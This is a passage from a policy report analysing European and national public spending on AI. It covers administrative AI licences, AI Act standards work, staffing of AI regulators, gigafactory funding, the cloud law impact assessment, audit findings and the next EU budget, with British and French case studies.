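These trials all tested AI from 2024 or early 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so the poor results on data analysis are probably out of date. Whether the time saved improves public services depends much less on the model.

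### Turning saved minutes into services

Suppose a licence costs €300 a year. A week of a public employee's time costs about €1,900, the figure used earlier, so the reported saving of 13 days a year is worth about €4,900. The licence pays for itself if about 6 per cent of that time becomes useful work. If each user also gets a week's training, which costs about €2,100 including the trainer, the share needed to break even over two years is about 27 per cent. Nobody has measured the real share. In the Department for Business and Trade, some people spent the saved time on policy work, and others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk.

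A saving of 26 minutes is about 6 per cent of a working day. In a team of 20 it adds up to slightly more than one full post, but each person saves only a few minutes at a time. To get more from it, a manager has to give the team more cases, shorten a queue or leave a vacancy unfilled. Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, compares this with electric motors, which American factories could buy in the 1880s but gained little from until the 1920s, when managers had rearranged the factory floor around them.

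Hill's think tank surveyed 1,265 civil servants in 2025 and found that 30 per cent used AI at work. Of those, 59 per cent at least sometimes used tools their department hadn't provided. That is about one in six of those surveyed, which suggests that a lack of approved tools was holding some offices back.

At €300 a year each, €100 million would buy two years of licences for about 167,000 employees. Government could use that money within months. Central funding would also solve a budget problem, because a department pays for licences in cash but saves only staff time, which it can't spend. Based on the trials' results, the licences would probably be worth the money if managers made use of the time saved. They would be a poor way to help the benefits office, whose problem is software that doesn't connect.

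Australia had a similar experience with a trial of Copilot. More than 2,000 people from over 50 agencies contributed to the evaluation, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. The benefits were limited to specific features and uses, and participants worried about becoming dependent on one supplier.

### What the Apply AI Strategy pays for, and who gets the orders

The European Commission's *Commission steps up efforts to accelerate AI adoption in the public sector* lists what holds administrations back: fragmented data, limited access to trustworthy tools, low AI literacy, and uncertainty about how to use AI responsibly. The Apply AI Strategy offers them targeted help with these problems but no separate budget. Splitting its roughly €1 billion equally among its eleven fields would give the public sector €91 million, close to the test sum. That is about €3.4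 million per member state, perhaps enough for one or two integration projects.

Much of the practical support comes through the Digital Europe Programme, which funds generative AI tools and helps administrations adopt them. Its work programme for 2025 to 2027 is worth €1.3 billion (European Commission, *Commission to invest €1.3 billion in artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and digital skills*, 2025), but that sum also covers cloud services, data and cyber resilience, and it overlaps with the Apply AI money.

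With so little money, the EU does best to pay for things that many administrations can share. If a tool for processing building permits costs €5 million to develop and all 27 member states use it, each one's share is under €200,000. Each country still has to pay to connect the tool to its own systems and train its staff.

The strategy also has an industrial aim. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that the Commission wants to reduce dependence on non-EU technology providers, and public offices are large, reliable customers. Spending €300 a year on each of one million employees would bring suppliers €1.5 billion over five years, more than the EU has firmly committed to gigafactories. European suppliers could borrow against such contracts, much as a gigafactory can borrow against commitments to buy its computing hours. This is a concrete version of CEPA's case for raising demand.

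So far, though, the orders in the large trials have gone to Microsoft. European suppliers would gain only if administrations chose them, and that could be expensive. Suppose a European assistant saved 20 minutes a day instead of 26. If employees turned all the saved time into useful work, the six-minute difference would cost about €1,140 per employee a year, nearly four times the price of the licence. If they turned only 6 per cent of it into useful work, the difference would cost about €70. People who believe the time savings reported in the trials should therefore be the most reluctant to accept a weaker product for the sake of industrial policy. Requiring data and software that can be moved to another supplier costs less and still gives European firms a chance at the next contract.

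Slow administrations would also waste some of the gigafactories' capacity. If public offices need three years to sort out their records and contracts, many of the computing hours meant for them will lose their value before the offices can use them.

### How a harmonised standard comes about

Uncertainty about responsible use is partly a matter of missing standards. The AI Act counts some systems as high-risk, including those that help decide who gets public benefits, and sets requirements for their data, accuracy and human oversight. The law is general, and harmonised standards turn it into detail in several steps:

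1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that names the legal requirements to cover.
2. National standards bodies appoint experts to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose working groups write the drafts.
3. In a public enquiry, national bodies and other interested parties comment on each draft, and the national bodies vote.
4. The experts work through the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote.
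5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

The last step must be complete before the law presumes that a firm following the standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission can reject a standard but doesn't write it. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its officials were observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office. They have no vote.

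CEN and CENELEC don't pay the experts who write standards. Their employers pay them, or they volunteer their time. A company that sells AI systems has good reason to pay an expert, because the standard will affect its costs for years. A patients' association has just as much at stake but less money. The EU therefore gives yearly grants to four bodies that represent consumers, environmental groups, trade unions and small firms in standards work of all kinds. The grants average about €4.2 million a year in total, and AI is only part of the work they fund. At that rate, €100 million would fund all four bodies for almost 24 years.

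Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that large technology companies dominate the committee. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. But a headcount doesn't show who does the drafting, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. Outsiders can't check, because the experts' affiliations aren't public. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the case summary that accompanies the European Commission (2026) reply. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days after that decision, urges the Commission to get the standards organisations to be more open.

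Money could buy some of that openness. CEN and CENELEC's members sell copies of standards, and the Commission refuses to release working papers partly because this would harm the organisations' commercial interests. A public grant that replaced the income from AI standards would remove that reason.

### Why the standards were late

The Commission made its first request for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a new one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. In October 2026, CEN and CENELEC published one harmonised standard, on how providers of AI systems should manage quality. The rest were still in development.

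Part of the delay arose because the experts started work before the AI Act was final. The Act was published only in July 2024, and the Commission revised its request a year later. The experts also had few existing standards to draw on. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, but rejected it for this purpose because it treats risk differently from the Act. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

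Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules. In an earlier article, he also blamed the complexity of the task, the standards organisations' limited resources, and the time needed to reach consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

In autumn 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on AI standards. They put off new AI projects that the Commission hadn't asked for and called for small drafting groups of experts who were already active, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. In that case, the experts deal with the enquiry comments only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s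 Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

The delay helped to change the law. In June 2026 the European Parliament and Council (2026) adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the postponement was partly meant to give companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply.

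Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only gained time, because the underlying problem is that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. If so, faster standards would have burdened some firms sooner. Other firms would have benefited from knowing the rules early, even strict ones, and a hospital that wants to buy an AI system is in a similar position.

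Several standards may not be ready until April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Even under the new dates, that would leave only eight months for the Commission to review them and for companies to adapt.

### Would more money have made them faster?

Let W be the months of drafting at the current pace, k the amount of expert time compared with now, and F the months that extra hours can't shorten, such as the enquiry, the votes and the Commission's review. Then

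total time = F + W / k

Suppose W is 18 months and F is 12. Doubling the experts' time cuts the total from 30 months to 21. Ten times as much time cuts it to about 14, and no amount of money gets it below 12. Experts also spend part of their drafting time disagreeing, and more money won't settle those disagreements. If they take up half of the 18 months, doubling the experts' time saves four and a half months instead of nine.

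The sums are small. If JTC 21 had 300 experts, €91 million would pay them all to work full-time on standards for two years. Most couldn't do that, since they're useful to the committee partly because they work in companies, hospitals and laboratories. New people would need months to learn the subject, and each would add another opinion.

The emergency measures of 2025 are the best evidence of what determined the pace of standards work. All of them changed rules or priorities, and skipping a vote, for example, costs nothing. But standards organisations can't raise a budget quickly, so they may have chosen these measures because little else was available. Smith's complaint about "limited resources" was real. Full-time editors, technical writers and pay for experts from small organisations would probably have helped, particularly if the money had come in 2023. Thirty such people for two years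 would cost about €9 million, less than 10 per cent of the test sum.

If the standards fail, the Commission could also write its own technical rules, called common specifications. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it wasn't planning to, but might publish guidance to fill the gaps, which it has since begun drafting. This work depends on officials who know both the law and the technology, and twenty more would cost €6 million over two years.

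### The AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

Most of those officials work in the AI Office, which had about 125 staff in 2025. If the office grew by a fifth each year, it would gain 80 staff-years of work over two years, at a cost of about €12 million. Even if it doubled its staff at the start of each year, which no regulator could do well, the extra salaries would cost €76 million over the same period.

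The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that received £100 million from the British government in 2023. By 2025 the institute's budget was around £66 million (roughly €76 million) a year. It could use more money than the AI Office because it runs its own experiments, which need computing time and contractors as well as salaries. An extra €100 million over two years would raise its annual budget by about two thirds. The maximum EU support for one large gigafactory, €1 billion over both phases, would fund the institute for about 13 years at its 2025 budget.

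Recruitment is the harder limit for both. AI companies also want to hire the people who can test frontier models, and civil service pay scales rule out most of what those companies offer. Paying 40 of these specialists an extra €150,000 a year each would cost only €6 million annually, but governments are often more willing to spend money on machines than to pay an official more than a minister.

A supervisor also needs access to companies' unreleased models, and it gets that access through legal powers or trust. A larger budget alone wouldn't have got the British institute access to Claude Mythos Preview.

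The length of the funding may matter more than its size. Someone with a secure job in industry is unlikely to leave it for a two-year contract. If the same €100 million were spread over ten years, the €10 million a year would pay for about 66 permanent experts. An AI Office that grew by a fifth each year could hire them all by the third year.

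## How the EU has compared its options

The European Commission normally carries out an impact assessment before it proposes an important law. Officials set out several options, estimate the costs and benefits of each, and explain their choice. The Commission did not do this for the gigafactories. Less than a year later, it produced an assessment of more than 300 pages for a law on data centres and cloud services.

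### The gigafactory proposal of July 2025

The European Commission justified the omission by the "very targeted nature" of the change. EuroHPC's founding regulation already gave it tasks in AI and quantum technology, and the proposal mainly added to them. The Commission's phrase fairly describes the legal text, but the proposal also moved €891 million out of other programmes and opened the way to sites that the Commission then priced at €3–5 billion each.

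The financial statement attached to the proposal has a heading for the available financing options, including redeploying existing money. Under it, the Commission wrote only that EuroHPC could take on the new tasks by reorganising its existing work. It didn't ask what the money would have achieved in the programmes it came from, or whether larger AI factories or rented capacity would have served the same purpose.

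In place of that comparison, the Commission called the amendment "the only way to fulfil the political commitment" that von der Leyen had made in Paris in February 2025. Building gigafactories does require a law that permits them, but they are one of many options for strengthening European AI.

The Commission debated the plan with the participating states on EuroHPC's governing board, held talks with governments, companies and funders such as the European Investment Bank, and ran a call for expressions of interest from April to June 2025. Most of those consulted might build, host or finance a site, so they could advise on the programme's design but had little reason to argue that the money should go elsewhere. For the quantum half of the same proposal, the Commission used a public call for evidence that also drew responses from research organisations and civil society.

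It also drew lessons from the AI factories, which it called "a huge success", citing the strong support of member states as evidence. It did not report how many companies had used the factories or what they had achieved. Several of the lessons concern how to keep up momentum and attract funding.

The Commission proposed an equally limited measure of success for the gigafactories, which was the number running by 2027. The programme will very probably miss that date. Seven running sites would also count as a success even if nobody used them. For quantum technology, the Commission proposed to count jobs and working applications as well.

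The best argument for proposing the gigafactories without an assessment is speed. The proposal came five months after the Paris speech, and the Commission hoped to open the tender before the end of 2025. The assessment for the cloud law took about 14 months from public consultation to proposal, so a similar one would have delayed the gigafactory proposal by almost a year. But the tender didn't open until 30 July 2026. If officials had started an assessment in April 2025 and worked on it while governments negotiated the regulation, they could have published it before any company had to prepare a bid.

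The legal procedure made it harder for anyone else to insist on a comparison of the options. The Council, where national governments vote, adopts regulations on bodies like EuroHPC after consulting the European Parliament, which can't amend them. The governments that voted were also hoping to host the sites.

### What the cloud law's assessment compared

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) starts from two problems, Europe's shortage of data-centre capacity and its users' excessive dependence on foreign cloud providers. Data centres in the EU had a capacity of 12.4 gigawatts in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts short of demand, and the Commission expects the gap to reach 19 gigawatts by 2036 without new measures. European providers hold 15 per cent of the European cloud market.

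For each problem, the officials compared three options, from voluntary cooperation to binding rules. The table adds up their estimates for companies, public authorities and the Commission from 2027 to 2036, excluding subsidies.

| Problem | Option | Costs | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Guidelines and working groups | €10–21 million | €1–4 million |
| Capacity | Faster permits, run by national governments | €114–268 million | €8–27 billion |
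| Capacity | Faster permits, run by the EU | €108–136 million | €5–12 billion |
| Dependence | Common definition of a sovereign service | €37–41 million | €2–15 million |
| Dependence | Voluntary checks and shared public computing | €1–5 billion | €8–18 billion |
| Dependence | Mandatory checks and joint purchasing | €5–22 billion | €23–66 billion |

The Commission chose nationally run permits and mandatory checks, and added two measures for EU funding.

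Almost all the benefit of faster permits comes from the time saved. A data centre takes 32 months on average from planning to opening. The Commission estimates that assigning an official to guide each project through its permits would save six months, and that preparing areas in advance would save another eight. The prepared areas alone would raise the value of a typical project to its owner from €58 million to €75 million, partly because only energy-efficient sites would qualify. The Commission counts this gain whoever the owner is, so its estimate includes gains to American cloud companies.

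The Commission didn't compare these measures with the gigafactories, but its estimates make that possible. It assumes that faster permits and some national subsidies would raise annual growth in data-centre capacity from 12 to 15 per cent. Starting from 12.4 gigawatts, that gives about 58 gigawatts in 2036 instead of 43. A tenth of that gain would be about 1.5 gigawatts, more than the minimum of 0.93 gigawatts that the seven gigafactories must provide between them at full size. Running the permit measures would cost public authorities roughly €110–240 million, plus whatever governments spent on subsidies.

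The two kinds of capacity aren't interchangeable. Many of the extra data centres would run ordinary cloud services, and public users would get no free hours in them. The three extra points of growth are also an assumption in the officials' calculation, and nobody has observed them. Even so, a government mainly worried about the total amount of computing in Europe should look at its permit process before chips.

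### What the assessment left out

The officials treated AI factories and gigafactories as part of the baseline, the future they expect without the new law, so no option includes more or fewer of them. Research and training appear only where they serve the cloud: research into energy-saving data centres, a training programme in cloud software, and help for small firms that adopt it. The officials did not weigh doctoral places, schools or the AI Office against anything else.

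The assessment also lacks real figures for the EU's own spending. Two measures would let EU programmes pay for research on data centres and for strategic sites, but officials modelled them with a "fictitious amount" to avoid pre-empting negotiations on the next EU budget. The assessment therefore can't show whether a euro of EU funding for data centres would do more good than a euro spent on anything else.

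The European Commission treats national subsidies more oddly. In the annexes, it puts the total cost of the measure on national support at €10.8 million over ten years, which covers only designing the schemes and handling applications. It counts the subsidies themselves as zero cost because companies receive the money that governments pay out.

The calculation counts subsidies as free, which is correct in the narrow sense that a transfer uses up no steel or labour. But if each euro of tax costs society €1.20, as in the earlier example, €1 billion of subsidies costs €200 million more than the companies receive. The money also had other uses. The officials say governments should consider these opportunity costs when designing tax reductions, but give no figure for them. Counting subsidies as free makes any subsidy that adds capacity look worthwhile.

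Moving public software to sovereign providers is the largest cost that depends on a judgement. Moving every application that might need a sovereign provider would cost about €86 billion, more than the highest estimate of the benefits. The Commission regards this as an extreme case and assumes that the law would speed up the move only for the most critical applications, which brings the cost down to €3–15 billion. This is reasonable up to a point, because authorities would replace much of the rest when their contracts expired anyway. But the law pays for itself only if authorities remain selective about which applications they move.

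The assessment does not report even the reduced figure consistently. Its body gives public authorities' costs under the mandatory option as €4–18 billion, but its summary table puts them in a band that ends at €5 billion. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the only part many readers will read, concludes that benefits exceed costs but gives no euro figure for either.

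The savings for public authorities also rest on assumptions. A significant part of the €21–61 billion comes from joint purchasing. The officials assume that a common EU buyer would handle 2 per cent of public cloud purchases at first and 20 per cent after ten years, and that the saving on each purchase would rise from 10 per cent to between 20 and 40 per cent. Large buyers do get better prices, but whether 27 administrations would hand over a fifth of their cloud purchases depends on politics, which the formula can't predict.

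Of the three capacity options, the nationally run permits that the Commission prefers would increase electricity demand and carbon emissions the most. The officials describe these effects but don't convert them into money, because they considered the available values too uncertain. The €8–27 billion figure therefore doesn't subtract these costs.

### The reviewers who refused twice

The assessment met more resistance in review than its final version suggests. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of assessments inside the Commission. Its *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains three opinions, the first two of them negative.

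The officials submitted their first draft in December 2025. The Board replied that they had not established why Europe lacked cloud capacity, or which market and regulatory failures were to blame. It called the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible" and asked them to put a money value only on benefits they could clearly link to a measure. It also asked them to better justify the target for European providers' market share. The final version aims for 30 per cent by 2035, although the Commission's optimistic forecast without the law is 17 per cent.

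The second draft, of February 2026, was little better. The Board found that the estimated benefits still seemed too high and that the costs of moving to new providers were incomplete. It concluded that the report "does not adequately inform the decision-making". The Board's second opinion is normally final, and the department responsible can then ask the Commission's political leaders whether to go ahead. In this case, the Board received a third draft on 30 April 2026 and gave it a positive opinion eight days later, but asked for the summary to show the costs of moving.

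The European Commission answered the Board point by point in an annex. It added part of the moving costs to the calculation and explained why it did not use the figure of €86 billion. It addressed some of the doubts about the criteria that favour European suppliers by making those criteria voluntary and giving them less weight in bids, which weakened the measure. The law also relies on a new cybersecurity certificate that does not yet exist. The Commission replied that the technical work was complete and only a short legal procedure remained.

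Outsiders had less chance to check the numbers because the consultants' research behind them, the European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026), came out on 11 August, ten weeks after the proposal.

The process can be slow, and a department that already knows what it wants can keep redrafting until a draft passes. But the Board made the Commission count billions of euros of costs that earlier drafts had missed or understated. The Board's first question is whether a market failure explains the shortage. The answer also determines whether a gigafactory adds anything to what companies would build anyway, but nobody had to answer that question for the gigafactories.

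### What the auditors say about targets

The European Court of Auditors usually examines EU spending decisions after they are made. Its first large audit of AI policy, *EU Artificial Intelligence ambition* (2024), covered 2018 to 2022. According to the audit, the EU was aiming for €20 billion of public and private AI investment a year over the decade after 2020, of which EU programmes were to supply €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

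The European Court of Auditors found that the EU's AI targets were "too vague and not updated" and that the Commission's coordination with member states had had limited effects. *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (Science|Business, 2024) reports that the EU also fell €600 million short of its spending goal because Horizon Europe started late, in 2021. The same article reports that the Commission had no accurate overview of the AI projects it funded and did not check on them after they ended. Without that information, it is hard to see how anyone could have compared the returns on research with those on compute.

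The Council of the EU agreed that AI spending needs measurable targets and indicators, as long as they don't burden the people who run the projects. Less than a year after the audit, von der Leyen announced the €200 billion in Paris. The auditors had asked for a clearer target, but this was another headline figure. It equals ten years of spending at the old target of €20 billion a year, though the two figures may count different things.

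The EU's microchip strategy is the best precedent for how its AI gigafactory plan could turn out. The EU wanted a fifth of the world microchip market by 2030. In a 2025 report, the EU's auditors noted that the Commission's own forecast was 11.7 per cent, and that the Commission controlled only about 5 per cent of the €86 billion the strategy was supposed to mobilise. It depended on governments and companies for the rest. For gigafactories, the EU has so far committed a little over 3 per cent of the €30 billion headline figure. If the next EU budget funds the second phase, that share would rise to 17 per cent, which would give the EU more influence than it had over chip factories.

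The comparison with chips isn't entirely fair to the gigafactories. Reaching a given share of the world chip market depends on what every competitor does, whereas the EU can finish seven sites regardless. This more modest target is easier to reach, but it can also be a worse measure of success, since a site can open on time and still be of little use.

### The 2028–2034 budget

The current EU budget is nearly spent, so any large change in the balance between the five uses will have to come in the next one. In July 2025 the Commission proposed €1,984 billion for that budget. The proposal would merge 14 existing programmes into a European Competitiveness Fund and keep Horizon Europe as a separate programme. The European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 01/2026* (2026) gives the figures for both programmes.

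| Proposed line, 2028–2034 | € billion, current prices | Share of the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | 175 | 8.8% |
| Competitiveness Fund: security, defence and space | 130.7 | 6.6% |
| Competitiveness Fund: digital leadership | 54.8 | 2.8% |
| Competitiveness Fund: clean industry | 26.2 | 1.3% |
| Competitiveness Fund: health, biotechnology and farming | 22.6 | 1.1% |
| Erasmus+, for education and exchanges | About 41 | 2.1% |

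None of this proposed money is available yet. The digital budget line covers much more than AI. Horizon Europe's budget would grow by 87 per cent from €93.5 billion, before adjusting for inflation.

The €4 billion the EU plans for the second phase of the gigafactories is only about 7 per cent of the digital line. Part of it could again come from research, because both funds can work through bodies like EuroHPC. If Horizon Europe supplied 85 per cent, as it did of the money redeployed in 2025, it would lose €3.4 billion, or 1.9 per cent of its budget, more than twice the share it lost the first time.

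The overall size of the budget matters more to researchers than the gigafactories. Governments that pay in more than they get back usually press for a smaller total. A 10 per cent cut to every line would take €17.5 billion from Horizon Europe, more than four times the EU's whole contribution to the second phase. It would also take €5.5 billion from the digital line and about €4 billion from Erasmus+. If governments cut the digital line by 10 per cent but protected the gigafactories in full, the rest of it would shrink by 10.8 per cent instead of 10.

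In the European Court of Auditors' view, the Commission's proposal gives no proper basis for analysing which needs the EU budget should address. The Commission wants to spend where the EU adds most value, but neither its proposals nor existing law defines what that means. Applicants to the Competitiveness Fund would not have to show that their projects add this value, because the Commission assumes that the fund does so by design. The Commission also has not assessed how much value the current programmes added.

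These gaps matter for the choice between compute and research because comparing the benefit of an extra euro spent on each requires a common measure. Most of the proposed indicators count outputs, such as the number of companies supported. By that count, a programme that gave 1,000 firms free computing hours would score the same whether or not the firms used them.

The Commission defends its approach by arguing that pooling money and acting across borders achieves what no member state could do alone, and that separate funds with clear tasks can each work in their own way. The first argument is strong for a machine that serves many countries but weaker for a subsidy to a site that one country would have built anyway. The auditors warn that separate funds could produce overlapping schemes.

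Some of the choices would also be made later and less publicly. The Commission wants to be able to shift money quickly between policy areas, and yearly or multi-year work programmes would settle how much goes to each activity. In some cases it could award money without an open call and include people other than independent experts among the evaluators. Flexibility is useful because AI changes quickly, and a sum fixed in 2027 for chips in 2033 is likely to be wrong. But an official could then move €500 million from data projects to chips with even less comparison of the options than in 2025. Small research fields would be at a disadvantage because they have no consortium of banks and builders to speak for them.

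The Commission also wants partners in joint bodies like EuroHPC, including hosting governments, to match the EU's contribution in money rather than equipment or staff time. The auditors welcome this, but it would make the second phase harder to join for a finance ministry that has struggled to find €200 million for the first.

National governments must agree unanimously on the total in the Council, and Parliament then accepts or rejects the budget framework as a whole. The two institutions write the laws for Horizon Europe and the Competitiveness Fund together and can change them line by line, so Parliament has far more say here than it had over the gigafactory regulation. At the start of December 2026 the framework was still under negotiation. Both institutions have pressed for European cloud capacity. Parliament called for the Cloud and AI Development Act in 2025, and that December the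 Council asked that it include common criteria for sovereign services. Both have agreed with the Commission to finish that law by the end of 2027.

The unanimity rule gives every government a veto, including the many that will never host a gigafactory because there will be at most seven sites. These governments have reason to prefer research grants or regional funds, which reach every country, unless free computing hours prove useful from a distance. A government could also trade its support for gigafactories for concessions on unrelated matters such as farm payments. The final sum for compute may therefore reflect the bargaining more than the value of compute.

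A late agreement on the next EU budget would also do harm by delaying new research calls and the contracts for the second phase of the gigafactories. By the time those contracts are signed, the chips from the first phase may already be losing value. When Horizon Europe started late, in 2021, the EU spent €600 million less on AI than it had planned.

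## How national governments have compared their options

National finance ministers, unlike the European Commission, can weigh spending on a supercomputer against spending on teachers' salaries. Britain asks officials for a business case before it spends. France has audited its AI strategy after spending money on it, Sweden asked a commission of experts for a plan with costs, and Portugal had to decide whether to match funding offered by the EU.

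### Britain shelves a supercomputer and brings it back

The British Treasury requires a business case for any large project. Officials following its manual, the Green Book, argue five things: that the country needs the project, that the chosen option gives society the best value, that a supplier can deliver it on acceptable terms, that the department can afford it, and that the department can manage it. To show value, they list options, which must include carrying on as before and a "do minimum" option. They discount future costs and benefits by 3.5 per cent a year above inflation and raise cost estimates to correct for optimism.

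Here is an invented example for a supercomputer, measured against carrying on as before.

| Option | Cost (£ million) | Benefit (£ million) | Net benefit | Net benefit if costs are 30 per cent higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the existing machine | 150 | 240 | 90 | 45 |
| Rent from cloud companies | 600 | 660 | 60 | −120 |
| Build a new machine | 800 | 1,080 | 280 | 40 |

The new machine ranks higher at the planned cost, although the extension returns more per pound. If costs run 30 per cent over, the extension ranks slightly higher. Treasury guidance suggests adding up to 200 per cent to cost estimates for equipment projects, so a 30 per cent overrun is a fairly ordinary risk.

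The method compares ways of meeting one need. A minister can use it to decide whether to build a computer or rent one, but not whether to buy a computer or train more nurses. The government chooses between needs in its spending reviews, where departments bargain with the Treasury over their budgets.

In October 2023 the Conservative government announced that Edinburgh would host Britain's first exascale computer, a machine able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The university expected it to start running in 2025. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the £800 million project and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, as the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported. The AI Research Resource gives researchers computing power for AI.

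The technology department said it cancelled the £1.3 billion because its predecessors had announced the two projects without putting new money for either into their spending plans, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. It kept another £300 million for the AI Research Resource because that money was already in place. The cancelled projects therefore failed on affordability, which is only one of the five arguments in a business case. A project can fail on affordability and still be the best use of public money.

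The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a new wing to house the exascale supercomputer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*. The empty wing was a reason to choose Edinburgh if the government ever bought such a machine, because another site would have had to build somewhere to house it. The £31 million itself was a sunk cost, so it was no reason to continue the project.

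A week after the announcement, *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (Coveney and Highfield, 2024) called for a long-term plan that would survive changes of government. Coveney, a chemist, uses supercomputers in his research and so had an interest in the outcome, but the complaint was fair, because a university can't recruit specialists for a machine that a new government may cancel.

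The government restored the funding within a year. In its June 2025 spending review, it set aside up to £750 million for Edinburgh. The Compute Roadmap followed in July, with more than £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Under the roadmap, the AI Research Resource is for AI research and the Edinburgh system is mainly for scientific simulation. For most other capacity, the government relies on private companies, which can build in "AI growth zones" with faster planning decisions and better access to the grid.

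The revived sums add up to at least £1.75 billion, about a third more than the government had shelved. The pause may also have led to a better machine. If computing per pound rose by 49 per cent a year, the average Epoch AI found for AI chips, £750 million in June 2025 would have bought about 30 per cent more computing power than £800 million ten months earlier. The gain was probably smaller for a scientific machine, and researchers lost at least a year or two of work on it. The government hadn't paused to wait for better chips.

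Research and skills did reasonably well in the same review. Public research spending will rise from £20.4 billion in 2025–26 to £22.6 billion in 2029–30, totalling £86 billion over four years. The government also promised an extra £1.2 billion a year for training and apprenticeships by 2028–29. A separate programme for teaching digital and AI skills, mostly to school pupils, received £187 million.

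The £1.75 billion for compute is only about 2 per cent of the £86 billion research budget. But keeping research spending at its 2025–26 level for four years would have cost £81.6 billion, so the increase is £4.4 billion. If all the compute money comes out of the research budget, it will take about 40 per cent of that increase, and inflation will use up most of the rest. Universities that welcomed both announcements may get smaller increases in their grants as a result.

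### France audits its strategy afterwards

France has had a national AI strategy since 2018. The national audit office, the Cour des comptes, reviewed it in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, published in November 2025. The table combines the review's figures for the first two phases, in millions of euros.

| Use | Planned, 2018–22 | Committed, 2018–22 | Budgeted, 2023–25 |
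|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 | 688, including higher education |
| Higher education, except doctorates | 128 | 0 | Included in research |
| Generative AI | – | – | 136 |
| AI in devices; frugal and trustworthy AI | – | – | 221 |
| Use of AI in the economy | 390 | 114 | 10 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 | No separate line |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 | No separate line |
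| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 | 1,055 |

The auditors don't list compute separately. In the first phase they counted it under research. In the second, the extension of Jean Zay, the public supercomputer near Paris, is one of several items under generative AI, so it can't have cost more than €136 million. France also invested in a next-generation supercomputer, which isn't among the schemes the auditors list. These budgets therefore don't show whether France spent too much or too little on compute.

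The auditors judged research most favourably, crediting the first phase with preventing France from falling behind and starting to organise a scattered field. Four new institutes brought together more than 500 researchers and funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs. But the auditors criticise the state for relying on short-term calls for projects. The institutes were chosen in 2019 but did not start work until 2021, when some of their research plans risked being out of date.

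The auditors also call the compute spending a success. Jean Zay opened in 2019 with much less power than the leading American machines, and extensions more than doubled its speed by 2022. After each extension, users asked for more computing time than it could provide. Like the queues for EuroHPC's machines, this is weak evidence of need, since most users pay nothing. Perhaps more usefully, France hired a network of engineers to help people use the machine, and the auditors say this helped inspire the EU's AI factories.

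Training did worst. The state spent none of the €128 million allocated in the first phase to higher education below doctoral level. It also cancelled a €77 million research programme on digital education after more than two years of preparation. The auditors found that by 2025 France still had not adapted its schools, universities and adult training to AI.

Support for companies that want to use AI was almost as weak. The second phase was supposed to spread AI through the economy, but the only scheme to help companies adopt it received €10 million, 1 per cent of the budget. An earlier scheme paired AI developers with companies and public bodies that had a problem to solve, but these sponsors later used the technology in only about one case in ten. One fund supported 46 public-service projects, which the auditors found interesting but isolated.

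In the first phase, research received a third more than planned, while the economic programmes received less than a third of what they had been promised. Research already had institutions able to apply for money and spend it. Programmes for small firms or teachers have to build that capacity first, so they lose funding when budgets change, even if the need is greater. The second phase was slow as well. By June 2025 the state had paid out €289 million, about 27 per cent of the budget.

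The clearest case of a missing comparison is the Health Data Hub, a platform meant to give medical researchers access to the health records of everyone treated in France. It cost about €80 million. The state stored the data with an American cloud company and, after an outcry over sovereignty, promised to move them to a European provider within two years, but missed that deadline. The platform ran at a fraction of its capacity, and researchers could wait more than six months for permission to use data. The Cour des comptes objects that the debate focused on hosting and that nobody weighed the medical and economic benefits of using the data against the actual risk. In the insurance calculation used earlier, the premium was the large amount of research lost every year, and France never estimated the chance of the loss it was insuring against.

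The audit has two weaknesses as a guide to future spending. First, it can't show what would have happened without the strategy. France rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, but that was too quick to owe much to a research programme begun in 2018, and private companies such as Mistral probably account for part of it. Second, the auditors' ten recommendations are for more or better work almost everywhere, and none names a budget line to cut.

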